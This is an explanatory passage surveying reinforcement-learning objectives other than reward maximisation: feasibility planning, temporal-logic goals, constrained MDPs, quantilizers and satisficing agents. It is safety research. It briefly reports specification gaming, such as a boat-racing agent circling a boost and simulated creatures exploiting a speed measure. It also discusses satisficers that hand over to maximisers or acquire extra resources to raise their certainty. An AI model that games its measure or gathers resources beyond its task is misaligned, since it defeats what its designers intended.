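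Part of the search can be done in advance as well. The agent solves the checklist alone, as if it could tick any item whenever it liked. Ringstrom and Schrater call this sublimation, and they prove that

κ(checklist, battery, position) ≤ κ(checklist alone),

provided that the constraints are separable and the checklist problem uses the most favourable chance of achieving the goal. Suppose the robot must collect a signature before it hands over a parcel. If it hands over the parcel first, the checklist alone has a feasibility of 0, and so does the whole task, in every house and at every battery level. The planner can discard that branch without working out how the robot would get anywhere.

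The bound can rule out a checklist but can't show that it is feasible, since a checklist that is possible in the abstract may still be impossible for a robot with a nearly flat battery. In Ringstrom and Schrater's illustration, a task with three goals and a rule about their order, the bound reduced the search by two tree expansions. It may be more useful that the agent can reuse the same abstract solution in a new environment without recomputing it.

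### The demonstrations

The honey badger's task from the previous section combines all of these parts. A sleeping bear guards the key to the mountain pass. The smell of honey or flowers would wake the bear, so the badger has to get the key first. It must also avoid a fire and reach a lake before it dies of thirst. Its moves go in the intended direction 95% of the time.

The best sequence of options the search found succeeds with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7. The search rejected one branch because the badger collects an item too early and the abstract checklist rules out everything that follows. It rejected another because every possible run ends with the badger dying of thirst.

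A plan with a 70% chance of failure is poor, but the method gives that figure before the badger sets out, along with where and when the failures are likely to occur. A user could then decide to keep the badger at home. The figure applies to a fixed sequence of options, so a badger that could change its plan along the way might have a better than 30% chance of success.

In a second demonstration, an agent needs $10 to get into a bar. It earns $1 each time it collects passengers from two hotels and takes them to the airport, which takes three options. Ten trips take 30 options, and a search that tries all three options at every stage ends with 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, leaves. Ringstrom and Schrater let the agent combine the three options of a successful trip into one abstract action. With that action added to the original three, the agent can reach $10 in ten actions, and the search tree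 has 4¹⁰ leaves, or about a million. (Both counts leave out the last two options, for buying a ticket and going in.)

The smaller tree depends on choosing the right abstract action. Three options can form 27 sequences of three. If the agent added all of them, the tree would have 30¹⁰ leaves, nearly three times as many as without any abstract actions. Here the choice is easy because the agent has already solved the one-dollar task and only has to repeat it. Ringstrom and Schrater point out that, in general, a search using only abstract actions isn't guaranteed to find a solution. A planner that maximises reward could also add the three-part trip to its options and reduce its tree in the same way, so the demonstration is better evidence for planning with options than for giving up reward.

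Ringstrom and Schrater also model a neuroscience experiment in which a rat had to run four laps of a square hallway to get food. Their agent has one option for each corner and combines the four into a lap, which it repeats. All of these demonstrations use small gridworlds in which the agent knows the exact transition probabilities from the start.

### How the method developed

Using the probability of success as the objective predates the option kernel. In *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation*, Ringstrom and Schrater (2019) planned for goals with deadlines among obstacles that change over time. They built time-varying policies from reusable stationary ones, and their value function could be read directly as the probability of satisfying the sub-goals.

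In *Jump Operator Planning*, Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate (2020) addressed tasks with many sub-goals and rules about their order, such as finishing all the purple sub-goals before the orange ones. For each sub-goal, they computed a shortest-path policy, then a "jump operator" that takes the agent directly from where it starts to where the policy ends. A high-level planner combined the jumps. If the sub-goals moved, the planner could reuse the policies for the new task, and for some kinds of task even the high-level solution stayed optimal.

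The 2020 method still used costs. Every step had the same large cost, obstacles had an infinite one, and the linear equations came from the class of problems that Todorov had described. These equations applied only when nothing was random. Remapping, one of the main attractions of the later theory, therefore already worked in a system that minimised a cost. That was possible because, without randomness, a total cost contains everything that an option kernel would.

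The option kernel matters more when outcomes are uncertain. Ringstrom's 2023 doctoral thesis developed the theory for policies that change over time and connected it to empowerment, a possible source of the agent's goals. The Task MDP is a more general version for options whose policies don't change over time.

### Limits

As the five-step battery showed, an agent that maximises feasibility can be too cautious. The long parcel route has a feasibility of 1 and the short route 0.9, and these numbers stay the same if the long route takes 4,000 steps instead of four. With a breakage penalty of 3 and γ at 0.9, a robot that maximised reward would switch to the short route once the long one took seven steps. The owner can set a deadline by treating lateness as a violation, but then the robot takes the long route if that route meets the deadline, however narrowly, and rejects it if it would be even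 one step late.

Maximising feasibility can also make the agent take too much risk, because it treats all failures alike. Suppose one route delivers the parcel with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks the vase, while another delivers it with probability 0.85 and otherwise ends harmlessly at a locked gate. The robot takes the first route, although many owners would accept a few more failed deliveries to protect the vase. The failure table distinguishes a broken vase from a locked gate, but the equation for choosing the policy doesn't use this information. An owner could forbid any risk to the vase by removing the first route. For anything between ignoring the risk and forbidding it, they would need a way to weigh one failure against another, such as the penalty c.

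The search also takes a lot of computation. A robot with one option for each of 100 positions has 100⁵, or ten billion, possible five-option plans. Limiting the options to useful places and discarding hopeless branches both help, but even a static checklist can make the search tree grow exponentially when it has many items. Factorisation makes the predictions compact enough to store but doesn't reduce the number of possible plans.

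The search returns a fixed sequence of options, which causes a further difficulty when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot's first option ends in the kitchen with probability 0.6 and in the study with probability 0.4. For its second option, the robot has one that works only from the kitchen and another that works only from the study. The best fixed sequence succeeds 60% of the time, whereas a robot that checked where it was before choosing its second option would always succeed. Ringstrom and Schrater don't provide a way to compute such adaptive plans, and name this as an important problem for future work. The robot could search again after each option, which would solve the problem in this example. But its first search would still have given this first option a feasibility of only 0.6, so the robot might have chosen a different one with a feasibility of 0.7 and ended up worse off.

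Finally, the method needs a correct model. The designer or some learning process has to supply the states, the transition probabilities and the affordance function, and Ringstrom and Schrater haven't tested what happens when these are learned from experience. Small errors could compound in long plans. If each of ten legs succeeds with probability 0.85 but the model's estimate is 0.9, the composed kernel predicts a 35% chance of success when the true figure is 20%. Ringstrom and Schrater suggest training neural networks to represent the world in separate parts of this kind, but they don't propose a method.

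Ringstrom presented the theory again in December 2025, in the last talk of the series that included the debate between Sennesh and Lowet. According to Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6* (2025), the discussion compared it with Todorov's linear methods and with goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns one policy that takes the desired goal as an input. Ringstrom said that the option kernel was better at predicting when things would happen and at combining skills for new tasks. An experiment could test the second claim by giving both kinds of agent the same experience of an unfamiliar environment and then a long task that neither has practised. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or any independent test of the method.

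## Goals as logical formulas and limits on cost

Ringstrom and Schrater's agent tries to reach a goal without first violating a constraint. A designer may want to impose other conditions on a run, such as visiting three rooms in order or returning to the charger repeatedly. Researchers often write such conditions in linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying how computer systems should behave.

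A formula is about propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "delivered" and "broken". Three operators relate them to time:

- F p ("eventually p") means that p is true now or at some later step.
- G p ("always p") means that p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("p until q") means that q becomes true at some step and p is true at every step before it.

With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the instruction to deliver the parcel and never break the vase becomes

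F delivered ∧ G ¬broken

A similar formula, ¬broken U delivered, requires the vase to stay unbroken only until the delivery. Feasibility planning maximises the probability of satisfying formulas of this second kind.

Operators can be nested. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write the task of swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there as F G up, or "eventually always up". The opposite order, as in G F charged, means that a robot must recharge again and again forever, though it can do other things in between.

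LTL describes infinite runs, so a finite run is treated as repeating its last state forever. A run that breaks the vase fails the formula even if it delivers the parcel. The agent maximises the probability that its run satisfies the formula, which is 1 for the long parcel route and 0.9 for the short one. As with feasibility, the owner doesn't have to choose a breakage penalty or a discount factor, but a late delivery counts as much as an early one.

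### Tracking progress with an automaton

The robot's position doesn't show whether it has already delivered the parcel or broken the vase. A program can supply this memory by translating the formula into an automaton, which has a finite number of stages and moves between them as events occur. Three stages are enough for the parcel formula:

| Current stage | If the vase breaks | If the parcel arrives and the vase is intact | If neither happens |
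|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | failed | done | carrying |
| Done | failed | done | done |
| Failed | failed | failed | failed |

The automaton starts at "carrying". A run satisfies the formula if it visits "done" infinitely often, which here means reaching that stage and never leaving it. Automata with this rule are called Büchi automata. Every LTL formula has one that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it, as *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) explains.

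The robot then treats its position and the stage together as its state, so its best action can depend on the stage. With 100 positions and three stages, it has 300 combined states, but it doesn't need to list them in advance because it can update the stage after each step by checking which propositions are true.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes that one common type of automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula it is translated from. For a formula of length n, that means roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ stages, or more than four billion at n = 5. The paper uses a type that is generally smaller but sometimes requires the agent to make a choice. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must either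 visit a red area or eventually stay in a green one forever. No finite part of a run can show that the agent will stay in the green area forever, so the agent has to commit to one of the two options. If it commits to staying in green and then leaves, it fails.

The reward machines described earlier are automata that also give rewards. For the parcel robot, the designer could give 1 for moving from "carrying" to "done" and −3 for moving to "failed". A robot that never leaves its charger gets 0, and one that breaks the vase before delivering gets −3. Both runs violate the formula, which doesn't distinguish between them. Subramani and colleagues proved that reward machines and LTL can each express goals that the other can't.

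### Why a discounted reward can miss the goal

An obvious way to train an agent on a formula is to give it a reward of 1 when the automaton reaches "done" and then run an ordinary learning algorithm. With γ at 0.9, the expected return is 0.729 for the short parcel route and 0.6561 for the long one, so the robot takes the short route, even though only the long one is certain to satisfy the formula. The robot would take the long route if γ were above 0.949. But if that route took 40 steps, γ would have to exceed 0.997, and a designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell how high to set it.

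Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen even with a goal as simple as F delivered. They describe a small environment in which no discounted reward selects the right policy for every set of transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the whole history. Their proof uses a similar conflict between a quick route that may fail and a slow one that is certain to succeed.

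Maximising the average reward per step over an endless run avoids discounting. If the robot gets 1 for each step in the "done" stage, its expected average equals the probability of satisfying the formula, however late it delivers. Formulas like G F charged are harder. A robot that recharges less and less often still satisfies this formula, but its average reward for recharging falls towards zero. Alur and colleagues proved that no single reward machine can handle such a goal in every environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) later proved that a designer who knows the environment's states and actions, but not its probabilities, can always build a suitable reward machine, though the reward sometimes needs memory.

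### How much experience a guarantee needs

For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. A user states how close to the best policy the result should be and how small the chance of failure should be. From those two numbers and the size of the environment, the user can calculate how many samples the algorithm needs. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. F delivered doesn't meet this condition, because a parcel that hasn't arrived after a million steps may still arrive later.

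Suppose the robot has to deliver a parcel to a house with two doorbells. Each ring of the right bell has probability p of bringing the customer to the door, and each ring of the wrong bell has the same probability of bringing a dog that destroys the parcel. Otherwise nothing happens, and the robot can ring again. The robot is certain to deliver the parcel eventually if it rings only the right bell, however small p is, and will never deliver it if it rings only the wrong one.

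The robot can practise with as many parcels as it likes, but until somebody comes to the door it has no evidence about which bell is which. Its guess is then right at most half the time in at least one of the two possible houses. The probability that nobody comes in N practice rings is (1 − p)ᴺ, so to keep the chance of failure below δ, the robot needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

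For δ = 0.1, that means at least 16 rings when p is 0.1, about 1,600 when p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, it can't choose an N that is sure to be large enough.

A discounted reward avoids this difficulty by giving little value to late success. With γ at 0.9 and p at one in a million, ringing the right bell forever is worth about 0.000009 and ringing the wrong one is worth 0, so both policies are close to optimal. An owner who doesn't mind waiting might still care a great deal about which bell the robot rings.

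Alur and colleagues prove a similar result for goals of the form G p. Suppose a robot must pass a vase every day forever without breaking it, using either of two corridors. In one corridor it never touches the vase, and in the other it has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it on each pass. If the robot always uses the second corridor, it is certain to break the vase eventually, but a thousand practice passes would almost certainly reveal no difference between the two.

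These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but an agent may still learn such goals in many of them. Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms on a version of the two-bell problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms learned good policies but needed far more samples as p fell.

A designer who wants a guarantee has several options. One is to add a deadline, such as delivering within ten steps and keeping the vase intact until then. Whether a run satisfies this goal is always known after ten steps, so a PAC guarantee is possible. Another is to find out a property of the environment beforehand, such as its smallest nonzero transition probability. A third is to accept an algorithm that returns a policy with its own estimate of the possible error, although in the worst case that estimate is 1, which is uninformative.

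*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that, with probability 1, eventually returns only optimal policies, but it gives no bound on when this begins. The algorithm works in stages. At stage k, it assumes that no nonzero transition probability is smaller than 1/2ᵏ, and it aims for an error of at most 1/2ᵏ with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. If the smallest nonzero probability is 0.001, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards. Eventually the permitted error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so every later stage that succeeds returns an optimal policy. The failure probabilities for all the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

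The user can't tell when that point has been reached, because it depends on the unknown probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues found that optimal policies appeared quickly on standard benchmarks. Their method covers goals of reaching certain states, but other LTL goals can be converted into this form.

### One policy for many formulas

The methods above train a policy to follow a single formula, while newer methods train one policy to follow formulas it has never seen. Each formula has its own automaton with its own stages, so the policy needs a description of what to do next that doesn't depend on which automaton it comes from.

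*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) searches the automaton for paths that satisfy the formula and extracts the next step of each. Each step is something to reach and a set of things to avoid. The agent trains on random combinations of these and, given a new formula, pursues one step at a time. If a step takes too long, the agent switches to another path.

The number of combinations grows quickly, so with ten propositions, a direct encoding of one step takes 10 + 2¹⁰ = 1,034 bits. Guo and colleagues reduce this by merging the agent's sensor readings into two, one for whatever it should reach and one for whatever it should avoid. For example, if the agent has a 360-beam laser scanner for each kind of obstacle, it keeps the shortest distance that any scanner measures along each beam. This works only if the sensors for the different propositions are of the same kind.

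They also criticise the common practice of giving a negative reward when an agent fails a formula, which they say is ineffective at keeping agents safe. Their agent instead learns a second value function for the worst future violation. If it can avoid a violation, it must do so before it may pursue the goal; otherwise, it minimises the violation. This requirement is supposed to hold in every state from which a safe path exists, but training enforces it only on average over sampled states, so the agent can still violate it in individual states.

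Jackermeier and colleagues object that an agent that considers only one step at a time can leave itself unable to complete the next. If it has to achieve a and then b, it may achieve a by entering a room that locks behind it, and then be unable to achieve b. Their policy therefore takes the whole sequence of steps as its input. They also shorten the description of each step by replacing its list of accepted cases with a logical expression. For example, if a step accepts a alone, a with b, a with d, or all three, but never c, the expression is a ∧ ¬c. A policy that has learned what a and c mean separately may then handle a combination it has never encountered.

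Both groups report that their policies did better than earlier methods on unfamiliar formulas. Guo and colleagues tested theirs only on navigation tasks, and both methods assume that the agent can tell exactly which propositions are true.

### Limits on expected cost

Some owners can tolerate an occasional broken vase but want to limit how often it happens. A constrained MDP expresses this by keeping the reward and adding a separate cost with a limit. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

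V(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where V is the expected return, C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. *The syntax and semantics of goals* lists constrained goals and temporal-logic goals as more expressive than Markov reward but still suitable for dynamic programming.

Suppose the parcel robot has no breakage penalty and γ is 0.9, but its owner limits the probability of breakage to 5%. As before, this allows the short route on at most half of its runs. The short route is worth 0.729 and the long one 0.6561, so the best plan takes each route on half of the runs and is worth 0.69255. The robot can choose by tossing a coin at the start of each run.

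The usual way to solve such problems is the Lagrangian method, which moves the limit into the objective with an adjustable price λ:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, this is an ordinary reward problem, since the λd term is the same for every policy. The short route is worth 0.729 − 0.1λ and the long one 0.6561, so they tie at λ = 0.729. (This is the old penalty of c = 0.9, discounted by the two steps it takes to break the vase.)

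| Price λ per unit of breakage probability | Best policy | Probability of breakage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.729 | always the short route | 10% |
| Exactly 0.729 | any mixture of the two | anything from 0 to 10% |
| Above 0.729 | always the long route | 0 |

No fixed price makes the half-and-half mixture the only best policy, which is an instance of the earlier result that a single reward can't express a threshold. The Lagrangian method therefore keeps changing the price. After each round of training, it raises λ if the cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under, for example by

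λ ← max(0, λ + C(π) − d)

When λ is 0, the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase 10% of the time, so λ rises by 0.05 each round until it reaches 0.75 after 15 rounds. The robot then switches to the long route, where it never breaks the vase, and λ drops back to 0.70. From then on, the robot alternates between the two routes and breaks the vase 5% of the time on average.

The average over the later rounds meets the limit, but half the policies exceed it. If the owner stops training after a round on the short route and installs that policy, the robot will break the vase on one run in ten. The owner has to keep both policies and mix them to get the right behaviour. During the first 15 rounds, the robot also breaks twice as many vases as the limit allows, which matters in a real house but not in a simulation. A higher starting penalty for breaking the vase would prevent this, but it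 would slow some deliveries.

Even theoretical guarantees tend not to ensure exact compliance. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal bounds on the number of samples an agent needs for goals that must keep recurring under one constraint, provided the agent can sample any action in any state. The paper leaves multiple constraints and exact compliance with the limit to future work.

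A limit still implies a penalty for breakage. At a 5% limit, allowing one more percentage point of breakage would raise the value of the best plan by 0.00729, which is 0.01 times the critical λ. But a limit and a fixed penalty can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. If a closed door lengthens the long route to six steps, its value falls to 0.531 and the critical λ rises to about 1.98. A robot with a fixed penalty of 0.8 would switch from the long route to the short one, and its breakage rate would rise from 0 to 10%. A robot with a 5% limit would still take each route half the time once it had worked out the new λ.

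### Penalties fixed before the risks are known

Some constraints aren't supposed to allow any violations. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for controlling AI agents that use software tools, gives a short argument that a finite penalty can't be relied on to enforce such a constraint. A safe action earns 0. A risky one earns G with probability 1 − ε and violates the constraint with probability ε, for a penalty of M. The risky action is better on average whenever

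(1 − ε)G − εM > 0, which is the same as ε < G/(G + M).

With G = 1 and M = 1,000, the agent takes any risk smaller than about one in a thousand. Raising M lowers this threshold, but for any finite M the agent will still accept a small enough risk.

The argument applies when the designer has to fix the penalty M before knowing what risks the agent will meet. If the designer already knows that ε is one in ten thousand, any penalty above 9,999 will deter the agent. Besanson adds that very large penalties cause numerical problems in training.

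A constrained MDP with a limit of zero rules out the risky action for any value of G. But if every route through a house carries even a one-in-a-billion risk to the vase, the same limit keeps the parcel robot at its charger, as strict priority for the vase did.

Besanson's SARC enforces constraints with a separate program rather than relying on training. The program checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks those that would break a hard rule. In a simulated purchasing task repeated with 50 random seeds, the system committed no hard violations when its checks were exact. When Besanson made the checks unreliable, the remaining violations depended on how often the checks failed, not on how many opportunities for violations the task offered. The simulation was designed to test the mechanism, so it provides little evidence of how often such checks would fail in a real company.

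### Naming events and detecting them

Someone has to decide which events matter, whether they are writing formulas or setting limits. A formula about the vase doesn't stop the robot from breaking a lamp. Language models can now help write the formulas, and *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control* uses one to translate plain language into LTL. The user still has to check that the translation matches the request. "Don't break the vase while delivering the parcel" could be translated as G ¬broken or as ¬broken U delivered, but only the first forbids the robot from breaking the vase on its way home.

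As with reward machines, the robot also needs a detector for each proposition, and detectors make mistakes.

False alarms are especially damaging when a formula contains G, because the automaton can never leave the "failed" stage. If the detector wrongly reports a broken vase on 1% of steps, then 63% of 100-step runs that leave the vase intact will contain at least one false report and be treated as failures. The robot may then learn to prefer short runs, even if they put the vase at greater risk.

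Missed events weaken a limit instead. If the detector misses one breakage in five, the short route appears to break the vase only 8% of the time. A robot with a 5% limit will then take that route on 62.5% of its runs and actually break the vase on 6.25% of them. An owner who knows the miss rate can correct for this by setting the limit on detected breakages at 4%. The correction fails if training leads the robot to routes where the camera has a worse view of the vase, because the detector will miss more breakages there.

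## Aiming for good enough instead of the maximum

A robot with a limit on breakages still maximises everything else. This is why the parcel robot takes the short route on exactly half of its runs and uses up its whole 5% allowance. In papers from 1955 and 1956, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people and animals mostly don't choose like this. He said they set an aspiration level and accept the first option they find that reaches it, because finding the best option would take more time and effort than it is worth. Simon called this satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the examples of somebody who stops flat-hunting when a flat is good enough and an animal that needs enough energy to survive the night.

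*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) expresses an aspiration level as a step function that assigns a utility of 1 to outcomes above the level and 0 to the rest. Suppose an animal needs 5 units of food and can choose between a place that always has 4 and one that has either 8 or nothing, with equal probability. Both average 4, but only the second gives it a chance of survival. If the animal needs only 3 units, the first place is better. Shinriki and colleagues cite foraging studies that found this pattern, in which animals tend to prefer variable sources when they expect to fall short.

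Simon argued for satisficing because searching for the best option takes time and effort. AI designers have another reason to consider it, since the measure they give an agent is usually imperfect. If a measure is accurate for 9,999 actions out of 10,000 but far too high for the last one, a maximiser picks the last one. The harder an agent searches, the more likely it is to find such an action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases. An agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to hit the same boost instead of finishing the race, and simulated creatures that were supposed to walk fast grew large legs and fell over.

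### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a version of satisficing called quantilization in a 2016 workshop paper. The designer supplies a measure and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted behaviour, such as how human couriers act. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by the measure, keeps the highest-ranked ones whose base probabilities add up to q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. If q is 0.1, it samples from the top tenth of the couriers' actions.

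Dividing by q makes the probabilities of the remaining actions add up to 1. (If the last action doesn't fit completely, it gets only the part that does.) The quantilizer's probability Q(a) of choosing action a therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the measure ignores, with c(a) never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1, even if the designer didn't foresee the harm. Suppose the owner measures only speed, and one courier run in 10,000 saves time by throwing the parcel through a window, which causes €500 of damage. The couriers are the base, and their expected damage is €0.05 per run. A maximiser throws the parcel every time, causing €500 of damage per run. A 0.1-quantilizer throws it in at most one run in 1,000, so its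 expected damage is at most €0.50 per run.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same guarantee does better on the measure than a quantilizer. If each action's probability can't exceed D(a)/q, the average score is highest when the best-scoring actions get as much probability as the limit allows, which is how a quantilizer assigns it.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. The essay *When to use quantilization* argues that human behaviour can be trusted because people may forget to mention a possible failure but shouldn't often commit it themselves. This trust doesn't help much with tasks that people rarely manage. If couriers succeed at something once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, and the bound then allows up to a million times the couriers' expected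 harm.

The derivation also assumes that the measure never underrates an action. Suppose some couriers ring the bell first, which is slower but prevents enough theft to offset the damage that faster couriers cause. A quantilizer that keeps only the fastest runs still causes the damage but no longer prevents the thefts. Carey proves that if the effects that the measure ignores can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the whole base distribution has a performance guarantee. If the ignored harm is limited but the ignored benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximisation, not anything in between.

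Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the measure differed from the real objective. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but scored points for leaning forward. In all three games, the maximisers scored high on the measure but did badly on the real objective, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

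Long sequences of actions cause another problem. If the robot quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, a harmful ten-step run can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the base. The designer can avoid this by treating the whole run as one action, but the robot then improves less. If a good run needs ten good choices and couriers make each one half the time, only one courier run in 1,024 is good, and a 0.1-quantilizer produces a good run at most 1% of the time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to many-step tasks and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that costs are independent. Harm that arises only from a combination of steps would violate that assumption.

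One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction of human demonstrations. Another approximation is to draw ten actions from the base behaviour and carry out the highest-scoring one, which makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the base behaviour. Both approaches need a good sample of the base behaviour, and errors in imitating it weaken the bound.

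### Giving the agent a target range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the designer lists several quantities that matter and gives the agent a set of acceptable expected totals for them, called an aspiration. The method needs no base distribution. For example, the designer could ask an agent to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each, without deciding how many apples an orange is worth.

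Suppose the parcel robot's owner wants six deliveries a day on average. The robot makes one round in the morning and one in the afternoon. A small round delivers one parcel and a large one delivers four. The robot first works out which daily totals it can still reach after each choice:

| Morning round | Lowest total for the day | Highest total for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 5 |
| Large | 5 | 8 |

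Six is within reach only after a large round, so the robot chooses that and delivers four parcels. Its target for the afternoon is now two. Neither kind of round delivers two, so the robot takes a large round with probability p, where

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 4 = 2,

which gives p = 1/3. The robot delivers five parcels on two days out of three and eight on the third, for an average of six. With a target of five, either morning round would do. The afternoon target would be four after a small round and one after a large one, so the robot would deliver exactly five parcels every day.

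When chance determines where an action leads, the agent keeps its target at the same relative position in each next state's range. Suppose a round leads with equal probability to a quiet street, where the robot can deliver 0 to 4 parcels, or a busy one, where it can deliver 4 to 12. The expected total can be from 2 to 8. A target of 5 is halfway along that range, so the robot aims for 2 in the quiet street and 8 in the busy one, which average 5. If the target is a range, the agent shifts it in the same way and shrinks it where it doesn't fit.

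The agent often has several acceptable actions, as in the morning with a target of five. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing among them in ways that improve safety, for instance by preferring actions that make the total less variable, resemble those of a default policy or keep the agent out of states where it could cause great disorder. They advise against maximising these criteria too, and suggest using them to weight a random choice instead.

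A target can also set limits on the probabilities of events. For example, the owner could ask for delivery on at least 90% of runs and breakage on at most 5%. The robot may then take the short route on any share of its runs up to half, whereas the constrained MDP requires it to take that route on exactly half.

The method requires that the agent has a correct model of its environment and that no state ever recurs. The agent also still has to do some optimisation, because it computes reference policies to find out which expected totals it can reach. For a single quantity, these policies minimise and maximise it. For several quantities, the agent looks for policies whose expected totals surround a point in the target set, and finds each one by optimising in a different direction. Dima and colleagues think that a learning algorithm could estimate these policies in larger environments, but they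 report only preliminary results for a single quantity.

### Keeping a running total near a target

In the six-parcel example, the robot meets its target on average but never on any one day. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to aim each run at a target. The method adds a running total, the "stock", to the state, and the agent maximises the expected value of a function f of the final stock. With f(x) = −|x|, the agent tries to finish as close to zero as possible. If it starts with a stock of −3 and gets 1 for each apple it collects, it should collect three apples and stop. If it starts with −2, it should collect two, so the designer can change the task by changing the starting stock, without retraining the agent. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach different final scores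 on request.

For a target of six parcels a day, this agent would deliver five every day and miss by one. The mixture of five and eight averages six parcels a day but misses the daily target by 1.33 on average. An owner who has promised an average of six parcels a day over a year may prefer the mixture, while one who has to staff a loading bay every day may prefer the steady five.

An owner can also ask for a range, such as four to six parcels, by making f zero inside it and negative outside. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their method can optimise the expected value of any such function if the task always ends and there is no discounting. In endless discounted tasks, the method can fail for functions with a sudden jump. Suppose an agent needs any total above zero and can earn 1 whenever it likes. It can still end up above zero if it waits one more step, so the planning method may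 have it wait at every step and earn nothing.

### Setting the level

A satisficing agent also needs a rule for what to do while it is below its aspiration level. Shinriki and colleagues study an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown average rewards. It picks the action with the highest value of

(share of past trials) × (average reward so far − aspiration level).

Suppose the robot has used route A on 90 of its 100 trips, with a success rate of 0.6, and route B on the other ten, with a success rate of 0.5. At an aspiration level of 0.4, A scores 0.18 and B 0.01, so the robot stays with A. At 0.8, A scores −0.18 and B −0.03, so it tries B. The robot therefore explores less familiar routes only when no route it knows meets its aspiration level.

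If the level of reward that counts as good enough falls between the average rewards of the best and second-best actions, only the best action qualifies, and satisficing becomes the same as optimising. If the level is unattainable, the agent never stops exploring. In simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, adjusting the level in response to evidence reduced the resulting losses. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), which proposes satisficing standards for deciding when an agent has to answer for a failure, also expects the levels to need revision as conditions change.

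### Can a satisficer still maximise?

The main objection to satisficing is that a threshold doesn't prevent an agent from going far beyond it. Suppose the owner asks for at least five deliveries and each parcel has an independent 95% chance of arriving.

| Parcels loaded | Chance of at least five deliveries | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.4% | 4.75 |
| 6 | 96.7% | 5.70 |
| 7 | 99.6% | 6.65 |
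| 8 | 99.96% | 7.60 |

A robot whose utility is Simon's step function maximises the chance in the middle column, so it loads as many parcels as it can carry. It could then install cameras to check its count or acquire spare robots, because the chance never quite reaches 100%. An upper limit on deliveries would stop it from overloading, but not from taking ever more measures to increase its certainty. An agent that minimises its expected distance from a target has the same problem.

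A target for the expected total avoids this. To average five deliveries, the robot can load five parcels on 74% of days and six on the rest, and it gains nothing from a seventh parcel or a spare robot. But it could also average six deliveries a day by doing nothing on nine days out of ten and handing over on the tenth to a maximiser that delivers 60. Dima and colleagues' preference for less variable totals would count heavily against this plan, which has a variance of 324, compared with 2 for the mixture of five and eight. However, that preference covers only the quantities on the designer's list. A maximiser that delivered exactly six parcels every day but wrecked the neighbourhood would still have perfect delivery figures. Staying close to a default policy would help, provided that the default never hands over to a maximiser.

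MIRI acknowledges that building a maximiser can be an effective way to satisfice, but replies that it needn't be an effective way to quantilize. If the base distribution builds a maximiser once in a billion choices, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100 million. This reply is good for a single choice when the base distribution describes how couriers behave, but much weaker when it describes how software engineers behave, because they train optimisers as part of their ordinary work.

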